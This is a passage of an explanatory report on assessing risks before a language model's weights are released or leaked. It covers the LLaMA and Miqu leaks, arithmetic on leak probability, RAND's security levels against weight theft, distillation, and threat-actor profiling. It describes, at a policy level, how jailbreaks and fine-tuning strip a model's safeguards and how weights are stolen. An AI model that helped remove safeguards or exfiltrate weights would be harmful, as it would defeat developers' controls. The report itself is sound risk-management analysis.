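# Assessing the risks of a language model before its weights are released or leaked

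## What the LLaMA leak showed and what the senators asked

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting the next word, over and over. Its abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines, some share them with chosen recipients, and some publish them for anyone to download. Once the weights are published or leaked, the developer cannot take back the copies, so any useful risk assessment has to be done before then.

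In early 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, shared a model called LLaMA with approved researchers, and within about a week it had leaked. Two US senators then asked Meta what it had assessed before sharing the model. Their questions are still a useful outline of what a developer should know before releasing a model's weights.

### Weights and who holds them

Training a language model takes far more time and hardware than copying its weights. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper in which Meta's researchers described their model, reports that training the largest version, which has 65 billion weights, takes about 21 days on 2,048 specialised processors. Stored at two bytes each, those weights take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The paper also presents as an advantage that a version a fifth of that size would run on a single processor.

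Developers let outsiders use a model in three main ways. With hosted access, the model runs on the provider's computers and users reach it through a website or a programming interface (API), as with ChatGPT. With a gated download, the developer gives the weights to approved recipients, each of whom then holds a full copy. With open release, anyone may download the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Meta and many journalists call such models "open source". *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the Open Source Initiative, which coined the phrase, objects to Meta's use of it.

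Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places these arrangements on a spectrum, with the decisive break where the public can download the weights. Until then, a developer can monitor use, update its filters, revoke access or shut the system down. It loses these controls once other people can run, alter and share copies that it cannot see. A gated download is harder to place because the developer chooses who gets the weights, but approved researchers run the model on their own machines. The developer has already given up its controls over those copies and has only the recipients' promises to rely on.

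If someone uses a hosted model to write fraudulent letters in bulk, the provider can notice the pattern, close the account and repair the filter that failed. These are service safeguards, which operate around the model and stay on the provider's servers when the weights are released or leaked. If the same person has the weights, the provider can't see the misuse and has no account to close. The weights may include a built-in safeguard, such as a trained habit of refusing such requests, but the person can weaken it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further. A developer that later discovers a flaw can publish a better version, but this doesn't change existing copies of the old one.

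### From a gated release to a public torrent

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, and withdrew the public demonstration after three days of criticism over invented papers and offensive output. Goldman reported that when people asked why access to LLaMA required an application, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed to Galactica's reception.

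People within Meta had also disagreed about releasing LLaMA openly. According to The New York Times (2023), the researchers who built it were in favor, but the legal and policy teams resisted, warning that open release might give a powerful tool to people with bad intentions and that Meta would take the blame. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that open release could also attract regulators who were already watching the company.

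Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a gated download. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it offered access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories, under a non-commercial licence meant "to prevent misuse". Applicants gave an email address and Meta vetted them, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted. About 4,000 outside researchers received the model, and requests soon passed 100,000.

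Meta's restrictions on who could download LLaMA held for a week. On Friday 3 March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies spread by BitTorrent, a file-sharing method in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. CyberScoop reported in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that someone had even asked Meta on its own code page to add the torrent link. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but maintained that the release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried the files. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to keep the model behind closed doors "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

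Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that the model had ended up in the worst position, still fairly closed to the general public yet open to any malicious person who went looking. He had a point, since a licence and an application form only restrain people who comply with them. David Evan Harris, a former research manager for responsible AI at Meta, made a similar remark about the terms of Meta's next model. He told Nover, in *Why Meta opened up*, that the only enforcement is the threat of a lawsuit. Nover added that this threat may worry a rival company but is unlikely to worry a criminal.

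Outsiders began working with the weights at once. According to Schneier on Security's *Open-Source LLMs*, programmers modified the model, sped up its training and shrank it until it ran on a laptop. A Stanford team built a chatbot, Alpaca, on top of LLaMA and put a demonstration online. Stanford took the demonstration down after one of the university's researchers got it to explain how to dispose of a body undetected and to write in support of Hitler's views. It could do this because the demonstration was a hosted service, but no one could withdraw the LLaMA weights, which were by then on thousands of other machines.

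### The charge in the letter

On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg. They were the chair and ranking member of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which had questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, three weeks earlier. Senator Josh Hawley's office (2023) published the letter. Their main charge was that Meta appeared to have released the model without any "meaningful risk assessment", although it could realistically have expected LLaMA to spread widely, with or without its permission.

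Meta had called the model's public spread a leak, which suggested that it was an accident and that the person who posted the link was responsible. The senators answered that Meta had released the model with so little protection that it should have known the model would spread, and must have anticipated abuse. They added that LeCun had described open models as key to the company's commercial success.

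Blumenthal and Hawley granted that open software and data can be an extraordinary resource for science, that outside experts with access to a full model can find and fix weaknesses, and that some research is much harder on a closed system such as GPT-4. They also worried that keeping the expertise in a few companies would stifle competition and entrench the incumbents. But they pointed out that a provider can update a centralised model in response to abuse, whereas a released model stays available to bad actors permanently.

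The senators had little evidence of actual harm. They cited Alpaca and people who had used LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder, a dating service, and conceded that the full scope of possible abuse remained to be seen. They also reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. Such a note is easy to write, so the comparison shows little about what a criminal gained. But the charge of a missing assessment concerns what Meta knew, or had tried to find out, in February, and does not depend on whether harm followed.

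### What Meta had measured

The public documents include an assessment of the models' toxicity, bias and truthfulness. Touvron and colleagues gave the models about 100,000 opening phrases from a standard test set and used an automatic service to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. On phrases that asked for a polite and unbiased continuation, the average score rose from 0.081 for the smallest model to 0.141 for the largest. LLaMA did slightly better on average than two comparable models on a test of stereotypes in nine categories. In another test, it often misread pronouns that went against the usual gender of an occupation. The largest model gave truthful answers to 57 per cent of a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. The researchers wrote that such evaluations "are not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

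Meta's model card, a short fact sheet that accompanies a model, covers similar topics. In *LLaMA Model Card*, a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Meta warned that the model had not been trained on human feedback and could produce toxic or false text, and that nobody should build applications on it without further evaluating the risks. Meta wrote "Not applicable" under "Decision thresholds", but in model cards that heading normally refers to cut-off points in a system's output, so the entry is poor evidence that Meta had no threshold for release.

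The senators complained that in these documents Meta appeared not even to have considered the ethical implications of its public release. This is unfair about ethics in general, since the card has a section headed "Ethical considerations", but it is accurate about release. The tests all examined what the model does by default, for a user with no particular purpose, and not what someone bent on fraud or hacking could get out of it. Neither document mentions unauthorised distribution, the spread of weights to people the developer never approved.

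The paper contained two results that bear on misuse, though misuse was not the reason for reporting them. The version with 13 billion weights ran on one processor, so someone misusing it would need little equipment. A brief round of fine-tuning raised the largest model's score on a broad test of knowledge from 63.4 to 68.9 per cent, so anyone with the weights could improve the model with little further training.

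Six months after the letter, The New York Times reported that people at Meta had considered misuse before release and had warned Zuckerberg about it. This is evidence against the senators' charge of a lack of "discernable forethought", but it also makes it harder for Meta to say that the consequences were unforeseeable.

### The questions, and what came back

The senators asked for answers by 15 June. Two of their nine questions concern Meta's use of its customers' data and are unrelated to the model's release. The other seven fall into six groups.

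| Subject | What the senators asked | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of spread (question 1, with 1c and 1d) | Did Meta assess how likely LLaMA was to reach people other than its authorised recipients, and with what consequences? Whom did it consult, and how did it weigh this against its research aims? | Meta published no such assessment. Its legal and policy teams warned of misuse, according to The New York Times. |
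| Vetting (1a) | How many researchers did Meta approve, and by what criteria? | About 4,000. Meta named the kinds of institution that could apply. |
| Technical safeguards (1b, 1e, 3) | What was there to stop the weights from spreading? What did Meta do in training to prevent help with fraud, self-harm or cybercrime? | An application process and a licence; filtering of the training data; no training from human feedback. |
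| Alternatives (5) | Had Meta considered an API, or a sandbox, meaning a closed environment on its own computers? When is full access necessary? | No known public answer. |
| Response after the leak (2, 4) | How did Meta track copies and limit damage? What did it change in its policies? | Takedown requests. Meta opened the next model to commercial users as well as researchers, under a licence. |
| Publication (6, 7) | Does Meta have rules for models that it should not release? Will it publish its evaluation of the risks, as OpenAI did for GPT-4? | The paper and the model card, neither of which deals with spread. |

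The question about alternatives is probably the most useful to a developer, because the answer depends on what researchers want to do. An API would have let them probe LLaMA's output without holding a copy, but not study how the model works inside or retrain it freely, and Meta had given that kind of research as its reason for sharing the model. The senators had accepted that a full model permits work that closed systems do not. A developer might reasonably conclude that some researchers need the weights, but it would then have to explain why 4,000 researchers needed them.

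Meta does not seem to have published a written reply. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science at a staff meeting that week. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reports that he argued in a podcast interview that present systems were still limited and that other companies had much larger ones, but conceded that superintelligence would call for a rethink. Meanwhile, Meta's leaders were debating in weekly calls whether to open the next model. Goldman reports that demand for the leaked model had surprised them, and that some executives asked what would happen if somebody used an open model for a hacking spree. Zuckerberg decided to open it, and on 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use, with weights that anyone who accepted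 the licence could download.

### The objections to the letter

Several people who spoke to VentureBeat took the letter as an attack on open-source AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called it a "nasty gram". He argued that lawmakers can regulate open source without passing a rule, by pressuring companies and later the platforms that host open models. Pressure from Congress can work this way, although this letter proposed no ban or licence. William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, and Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, suspected that commercial rivals had helped raise the alarm. They offered little evidence beyond the precedent of Microsoft's old campaign against Linux, the free operating system.

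Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building its own open models, disputed the claims of harm. He said that spammers would not bother with LLaMA because they have cheaper ways of producing spam, and that society does not restrict programming languages merely because some people write malicious programs in them. He may well have been right about bulk spam. His argument is weaker for messages tailored to one victim, because the labour of writing them was part of what limited such fraud.

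Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, made the most substantial case that releasing LLaMA was not an unacceptable risk, though he acknowledged that people could use it for disinformation or spam. LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the leading closed models, and not dramatically bigger than open models already in circulation. By June a laboratory backed by the United Arab Emirates government had published an even better open model, so he thought LLaMA's release had made little difference to the spread of the technology. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to the risk from existing models and tools.

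This is the right kind of argument, but parts of it are weak. Size was a poor guide to ability in this case. Touvron and colleagues had shown that their 13-billion-weight model beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most tests. The Emirati model appeared about three months after the leak, so Meta could not have counted on it in February. The gap that reassured Manning has also shrunk since. Zhang cites estimates that open-weight models now trail the best closed models by six months to a year, so a developer whose argument relies on open models having modest abilities has to check each time that this is still true.

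Manning's argument does not answer the senators' first question, which was whether anyone at Meta had assessed the likelihood and consequences of a leak before sharing the weights. Manning, a professor outside the company, judged the consequences tolerable in June, after the leak. The senators' letter is not binding, but the standard behind it is clear enough to apply to other releases: a developer is responsible for the spread it can foresee as well as the spread it intends. Under that standard, a company that shares weights with approved recipients has to assess what strangers could do with them, just as it would before an open release, and how far it can trust its access controls. Such an assessment need not have kept LLaMA from researchers. Meta could have tested an argument like Manning's in January 2023 and published the result with the model.

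## Estimating whether restricted weights will leak

The senators asked Meta how likely LLaMA was to reach people it had not approved. A developer can roughly estimate that chance by considering each possible route separately. An approved recipient may pass the weights on, an employee of the developer may copy them, an outsider may steal them, or a company that hosts or uses the model may lose control of its copy.

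### Approved recipients and the Miqu leak

LLaMA had gone to thousands of researchers, but the French company Mistral lost control of a model it had shared with only a few customers. Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and somebody posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that its prompt format matched Mistral's and that it scored close to GPT-4 on one test.

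Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a post on X quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The employee had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Mensch added that the company had distributed the model "quite openly", which suggests that Mistral had not tried very hard to contain it. He also appears to have asked the uploader for credit rather than asking them to remove the files.

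Mensch did not name the customer or say how many customers had copies, and the public account of the leak depends on his statement. His description of the model as old was true but made the loss sound small. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest published model, in most early user tests.

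The leaker was an employee of the customer, which matters when estimating the risk of a leak. Mistral had approved the company, but anyone there who could copy the files could have leaked them.

The two leaks do not give a leak rate, because nobody has published a count of the gated downloads that stayed private. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, cites both leaks as evidence that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

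### The arithmetic of many copies

Even without a measured leak rate, a developer can work out how the risk grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance that all *n* recipients keep them private is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table shows the chance of at least one leak at this rate and two others.

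| Chance that each recipient leaks | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

If each recipient independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, a leak becomes more likely than not at 693 recipients. With 4,000 recipients, roughly the number of researchers who received LLaMA, the chance of a leak is 98 per cent. A developer could therefore consider each recipient trustworthy and still have to expect a leak.

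The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, and it means little until the developer says what it covers. If it is a yearly rate, the chance of at least one leak among 100 recipients over three years is 26 per cent. It also matters whether the rate applies to organisations or to people, and the Miqu leak is a reason to apply it to people. If 40 companies receive a model and 2,000 of their staff can copy it, the chance of at least one leak is 4 per cent if the rate applies to each company and 86 per cent if it applies to each member of staff.

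Vetting lowers the rate, and a shorter list lowers the number of recipients. A tenfold cut in either has nearly the same effect, as the table shows. Vetting helps most when a few recipients carry most of the risk. If 99 of 100 recipients each have a 0.01 per cent chance of leaking the weights and the other has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of a leak is about 11 per cent. Turning that one applicant away reduces it to about 1 per cent. This only works if the vetting can identify that applicant, and a check that someone works at a university probably can't.

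The formula also assumes that recipients leak independently, but they may use the same cloud provider or share the view that the model should be public. If the rate for each recipient is right, such common causes make leaks cluster, and the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where either every recipient leaks or none does, the chance is 0.1 per cent however many recipients there are. If the developer left a common weakness out of the rate, the chance is higher than the formula gives. For example, if a flaw in the download tool has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the weights, the total for ten recipients is about 3 per cent instead of 1, and even with a single recipient it stays above 2. When the developer has included every cause in the individual chances, their sum is an upper limit on the risk, whether or not the recipients are independent.

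### Insiders, thieves and RAND's security levels

People can also steal weights from the developer's own machines. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, among them security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these against some real system. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others involve bribing an employee, planting a job candidate, compromising a supplier or breaking in by force. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. Even if a developer guards its main servers well, a thief can still take another copy from a less secure machine.

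RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. An employee may not need to break in to steal the weights, so the number of staff who can copy them matters, as does the number of recipients. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of staff who can copy them fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. As a compromise, RAND suggests letting staff work with the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy.

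RAND sorts protection into five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attacker it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access logs, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, records of every copy, outside security reviews |
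| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access only through restricted software, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely disconnected network, eight independent layers |

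The hardware limits at SL4 rely on the weight files being large. A terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days to copy through a connection capped at one megabyte a second. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps were very useful and barely inconvenienced legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed normal work.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Expert opinion about the upper levels ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would stop anyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

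Nevo and colleagues also scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method is for each class of attacker. A developer can use the scores to find its weak points, but they are not probabilities of theft. Each score is a rough average of expert opinion about a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 protection, and a successful operation may be just one step towards the weights. Repeated attempts raise the chance that one will succeed. Many of RAND's national security experts said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, which RAND gives as another reason to suspect that the scores are too low.

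### Where developers stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts the security of the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. At that level, they can probably stop criminals and most insiders, but not a capable state making a serious effort. This estimate is an outsider's judgement of the companies as a group. A later RAND report on protecting research ideas says only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" measures like those of the lower security levels.

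Developers' commitments are hard to compare because they use different scales. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger protection for weights with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's levels are separate from RAND's, so its level 3 should not be confused with SL3. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a survey of the 2025 policies, says Anthropic's level 3 aims for strong protection against "non-state attackers". At level 4, Anthropic promised protection from states, which would correspond to about SL5 on RAND's scale. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that, without a more detailed plan, this promise is little better than "trust us". The same article reports that Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research, and that OpenAI had not yet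 written its standard for higher security.

Companies revise these policies often, so anyone relying on one should check the current version. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. Zhang noted in June 2026 that the policies' effectiveness in practice remains largely untested. A published security level is therefore better evidence of what a company intends than of how well its weights are actually protected.

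An estimate should also distinguish theft from public spread. A state that steals a model may have good reason to keep it to itself, whereas criminals may sell the weights and an aggrieved employee may post them. A developer at SL3 can't rule out a state stealing its weights, but that theft would not necessarily make them public.

### Partners' copies and the combined estimate

A security level describes particular systems, so weights held on another organisation's systems are only as safe as those systems are. RAND therefore includes, among the settings that need protection, a separate organisation running the model on its own premises. If a developer at SL3 sends its weights to a laboratory at SL1, the laboratory's copy has only SL1 protection.

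Sharing a restricted model with partners increases the number of people who have access to it, as Anthropic's experience in April 2026 illustrates. The company had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to about 40 companies so that they could improve their defences before a wider release. Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group was using it anyway, and Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a vendor's systems. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the group got in on the day of the launch. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The reports describe unauthorised use of the model and do not say that anyone took its weights, so Anthropic might still have been able to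 cut off the group's access.

A developer can combine its estimates for each route using the same arithmetic as before. Suppose that over a year the chance of a leak is 9.5 per cent through 100 recipients, 2 per cent through insiders, 5 per cent through outside theft and 3 per cent through hosting partners. If the routes are independent, the chance of no leak through any of them is 0.905 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.82, which leaves an 18 per cent chance of a leak. Dropping the outside recipients would still leave a chance of nearly 10 per cent. These figures are guesses, but with them the developer can see which guess affects the total most and replace it with evidence.

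### Distillation

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model, usually a smaller one, to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, gives an example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

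RAND counts distillation among its 38 methods of attack, but it gives an attacker less than stolen weights would, because it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do and the new model still takes computing power to train. It also requires continued access to the original, so a provider can try to prevent it by banning accounts and limiting use. Still, attackers can use distillation to copy some of a model's skills even if the developer offers only hosted access and the weights never leak.

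In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies drew billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models, often through resellers that hid who was asking. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, and advise American providers to watch for suspicious patterns, share what they learn and subtly degrade the answers they give to suspected distillers. China's foreign ministry rejected the claims as "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

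Few people dispute that distillation happens, but its importance is contested. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from June, argues that distilled data is a helpful start but not the main driver of Chinese progress. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for those claims. The September advisory asserted that Moonshot had used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

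The agencies infer the importance of distillation largely from its scale, which is weak evidence. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, examined figures that Anthropic had published in February. Anthropic had counted over 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax might have gained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference. He called quantity a crude measure, because a stronger model's answers sometimes worsen the model trained on them, and because the best models now also need large-scale practice on their own output. The advisory's account of DeepSeek is also inconsistent, because it places that campaign between late 2024 and mid-2025 but lists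 GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the distilled models.

A developer should ask which of its model's dangerous skills someone could teach to another model using only the first model's answers, and how many answers that would take. This matters even if the chance of weight theft is close to zero.

### When to assess a model as if it were public

The expected harm from a leak is roughly the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm that would follow if anyone could get the weights. Publishing the weights raises the chance to 100 per cent and leaves the harm much the same. If giving the weights to 1,000 recipients makes the chance of a leak 63 per cent, the restrictions remove only a little over a third of the expected harm. So when a leak is likely, a developer needs to know how large the harm would be, and should run the same tests it would run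 before publishing the weights.

How likely a leak must be to justify studying its risks depends on what the model can do. A 1 per cent chance is worth taking seriously if the model could help somebody cause mass deaths, while a 60 per cent chance may not justify much work if the model just writes mediocre spam. The developer therefore needs some idea of the harm before it can decide how thoroughly to study it, and a quick first round of tests is usually a sensible way to get one. If the developer can't say whether the chance of a leak is nearer 5 per cent or 50, it should use the higher figure, because a few unnecessary tests would do far less harm than the leak of a dangerous model that nobody had tested.

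The rule concerns what to assess and does not imply that a developer may as well publish. Even if the chance of a leak is 63 per cent, there is a 37 per cent chance that the weights will not leak, and a leak after six months still gives defenders that time to prepare. A leaked model may also do less harm than a published one. Miqu, for example, leaked as a compressed copy, and many law-abiding companies will not build on stolen weights. However, an open release gives defenders the model at the same time as attackers, whereas after a leak the people who respect the licence may be the only ones without it.

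## Deciding who might misuse the weights, and for what

The harm from a leak or an open release depends on who gets the weights and what they try to do with them. Developers cannot test for every misuse, so they have to decide which people and harms to worry about before they design their tests. They usually do this through threat modelling, which means working out step by step how a particular actor could use the model to cause a particular harm.

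### From an actor to a harm

A threat model specifies an actor, a harmful goal, the steps towards it and where the language model would help. Suppose a small gang wants to send thousands of parents the kind of note the senators described, in which someone posing as their son asks for money. The gang has to find the parents' contact details, learn enough about each family to sound convincing, write the messages, answer the parents who reply, collect the money and move it before a bank freezes the account. A language model could write the messages and carry on the conversations, but it could not supply the bank accounts. If the gang can launder only a hundred payments a week, better messages may hardly increase the amount it steals.

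*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to focus particularly on "bottleneck capabilities", the abilities that most directly determine whether a harm can happen. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, developed the framework together. In the gang's case the bottleneck is laundering, which the model does not help with. For a different gang that had plenty of accounts but nobody who writes good English, the bottleneck would be the writing.

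The best-known scheme for listing the steps in a cyberattack, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, has seven stages, from studying the target to acting inside its systems. Zhang objects that such schemes describe attacks that have already happened, whereas a developer has to think about people who have not yet acted. The stages are still useful as a checklist. For example, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model can help users find and exploit software flaws but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. This finding is less reassuring about a competent hacker who needs help with one stage than about a beginner who wants the model to do everything.

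### Why one capable team is enough

Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers of open weights into four tiers. Ordinary users don't modify the weights and rely on existing software and on jailbreaks, which are published prompts that bypass a model's refusals. Skilled developers have a single powerful machine and use free tools to fine-tune or edit a model. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build larger automated systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

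Assessing each tier separately can understate the risk from ordinary users, because they don't need to remove a model's built-in safeguards themselves. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered model, which ordinary users can then download and run. The developer therefore has to ask whether anybody with access to the weights could alter the model and would be willing to share the result.

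The framework also argues that misuse of the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. This is only partly consistent with the point about sharing. One team can pay to alter a model for everyone, but each user still needs hardware to run it or somebody willing to host it. A developer should estimate the cost of altering a model separately from the cost of running it. The cost of running it can also fall after release, as it did when programmers shrank LLaMA until it ran on a laptop.

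### Zhang's six attributes

The four tiers rank people mainly by what they can do to a model. They are of little use for describing a trained microbiologist who has hardly used AI, or a rich criminal group that knows nothing about its target. Zhang's taxonomy describes an actor by six attributes, each divided into four or five levels. The last column of the table shows Zhang's example of a small criminal group that wants quick money from hacking.

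| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level | The criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Types prompts into existing services | Makes breakthroughs in what models can do | Builds automated workflows around a model |
| Prior domain knowledge (expertise in the harmful field) | None | Intuitive mastery | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organisational capacity | One person, or a few who share all the work | An institution of 100 or more people | Five people with an informal leader |
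| Operational infrastructure (tools and facilities already to hand) | Whatever the public can get | Large, permanent facilities | Commercial hacking tools and rented infrastructure |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | A day to a week |

Zhang based the money levels on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in today's money, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on making the nerve agent sarin. The evidence for the time levels is weaker. For physical attacks, it consists of records of how long terrorists spent planning. For hacking, it is how long intruders stayed in a system before anyone noticed, which was a median of 14 days in 2025 and excludes the time they spent preparing.

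Few developers describe actors in this much detail. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies in April 2026 and found that Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor at all for hacking or for weapons of mass destruction. Others used phrases such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Magic, a small company, was the most specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published very little of this kind, although they have the least control after release.

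### Fixing the profile before the test

Zhang wants developers to settle these profiles before they test, much as medical researchers and economists commit to a plan of analysis before they see their data. Otherwise, if beginners given the model fail at a dangerous task but trained people succeed, a company keen to release could decide that it had only ever been worried about beginners. A profile written in advance makes that harder. It also settles details that can change the result. For example, whether a model passes if it succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred depends on how much time and money the actor has.

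Profiles also make results comparable. If one laboratory measures how much a model helps novices and another measures how much it helps experts, their estimates of marginal risk start from different baselines, and a reader may not notice.

The criminal group in the table is weakest in domain knowledge. Zhang would therefore test whether the model makes up for this gap by researching targets, explaining their weaknesses and lowering the skill that particular attacks require. Testers would work over several linked sessions, as five people with a week might. The test's budget should also match the group's. Zhang cites a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute that models succeed at more hacking tasks when they can generate more text, so a test with a few dollars of computing could badly understate what this group could do with $50,000.

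Zhang's other example is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, working alone for several months with little money. This person already knows the field, so a quiz on biological facts would show little about how much danger the model adds. Zhang suggests recruiting testers with doctorates and seeing whether the model helps them plan. A developer that described both actors as "moderately capable" might use the same test for both and learn little about either.

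The levels leave more room for judgement than the table suggests. Zhang writes that the researcher has minimal experience of AI beyond consumer services. That description fits the lowest level of technical sophistication, but Zhang assigns the second, which is for people who run their own models. The difference matters for open weights because it determines whether the researcher could use a downloaded copy without help. A developer should write down each level and the reason for it.

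Zhang also recommends matching the testers' methods to the actor's technical skill, with clever prompts for a beginner and fine-tuning for an expert. This is sensible for a hosted model but would understate the risk of open weights, because a beginner can download a version that an expert has already altered. It is safer to remove the built-in safeguards before testing any profile, and to use the actor's skill only to decide what tools the testers may build around the model.

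### Which harms to include

Zhang's taxonomy covers hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These could do the most damage in a single incident, but an assessment limited to them would miss far more common crimes. The framework by Tse and colleagues adds large-scale manipulation and mentions deepfakes and phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), but not sexual abuse imagery. A developer should consider at least the five harms below.

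| Harm | Where a model might help | What the actor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Finding and exploiting software flaws | A way into the target and a way to profit |
| Chemical or biological attack | Explaining specialist knowledge, solving laboratory problems | Materials, equipment and practical skill |
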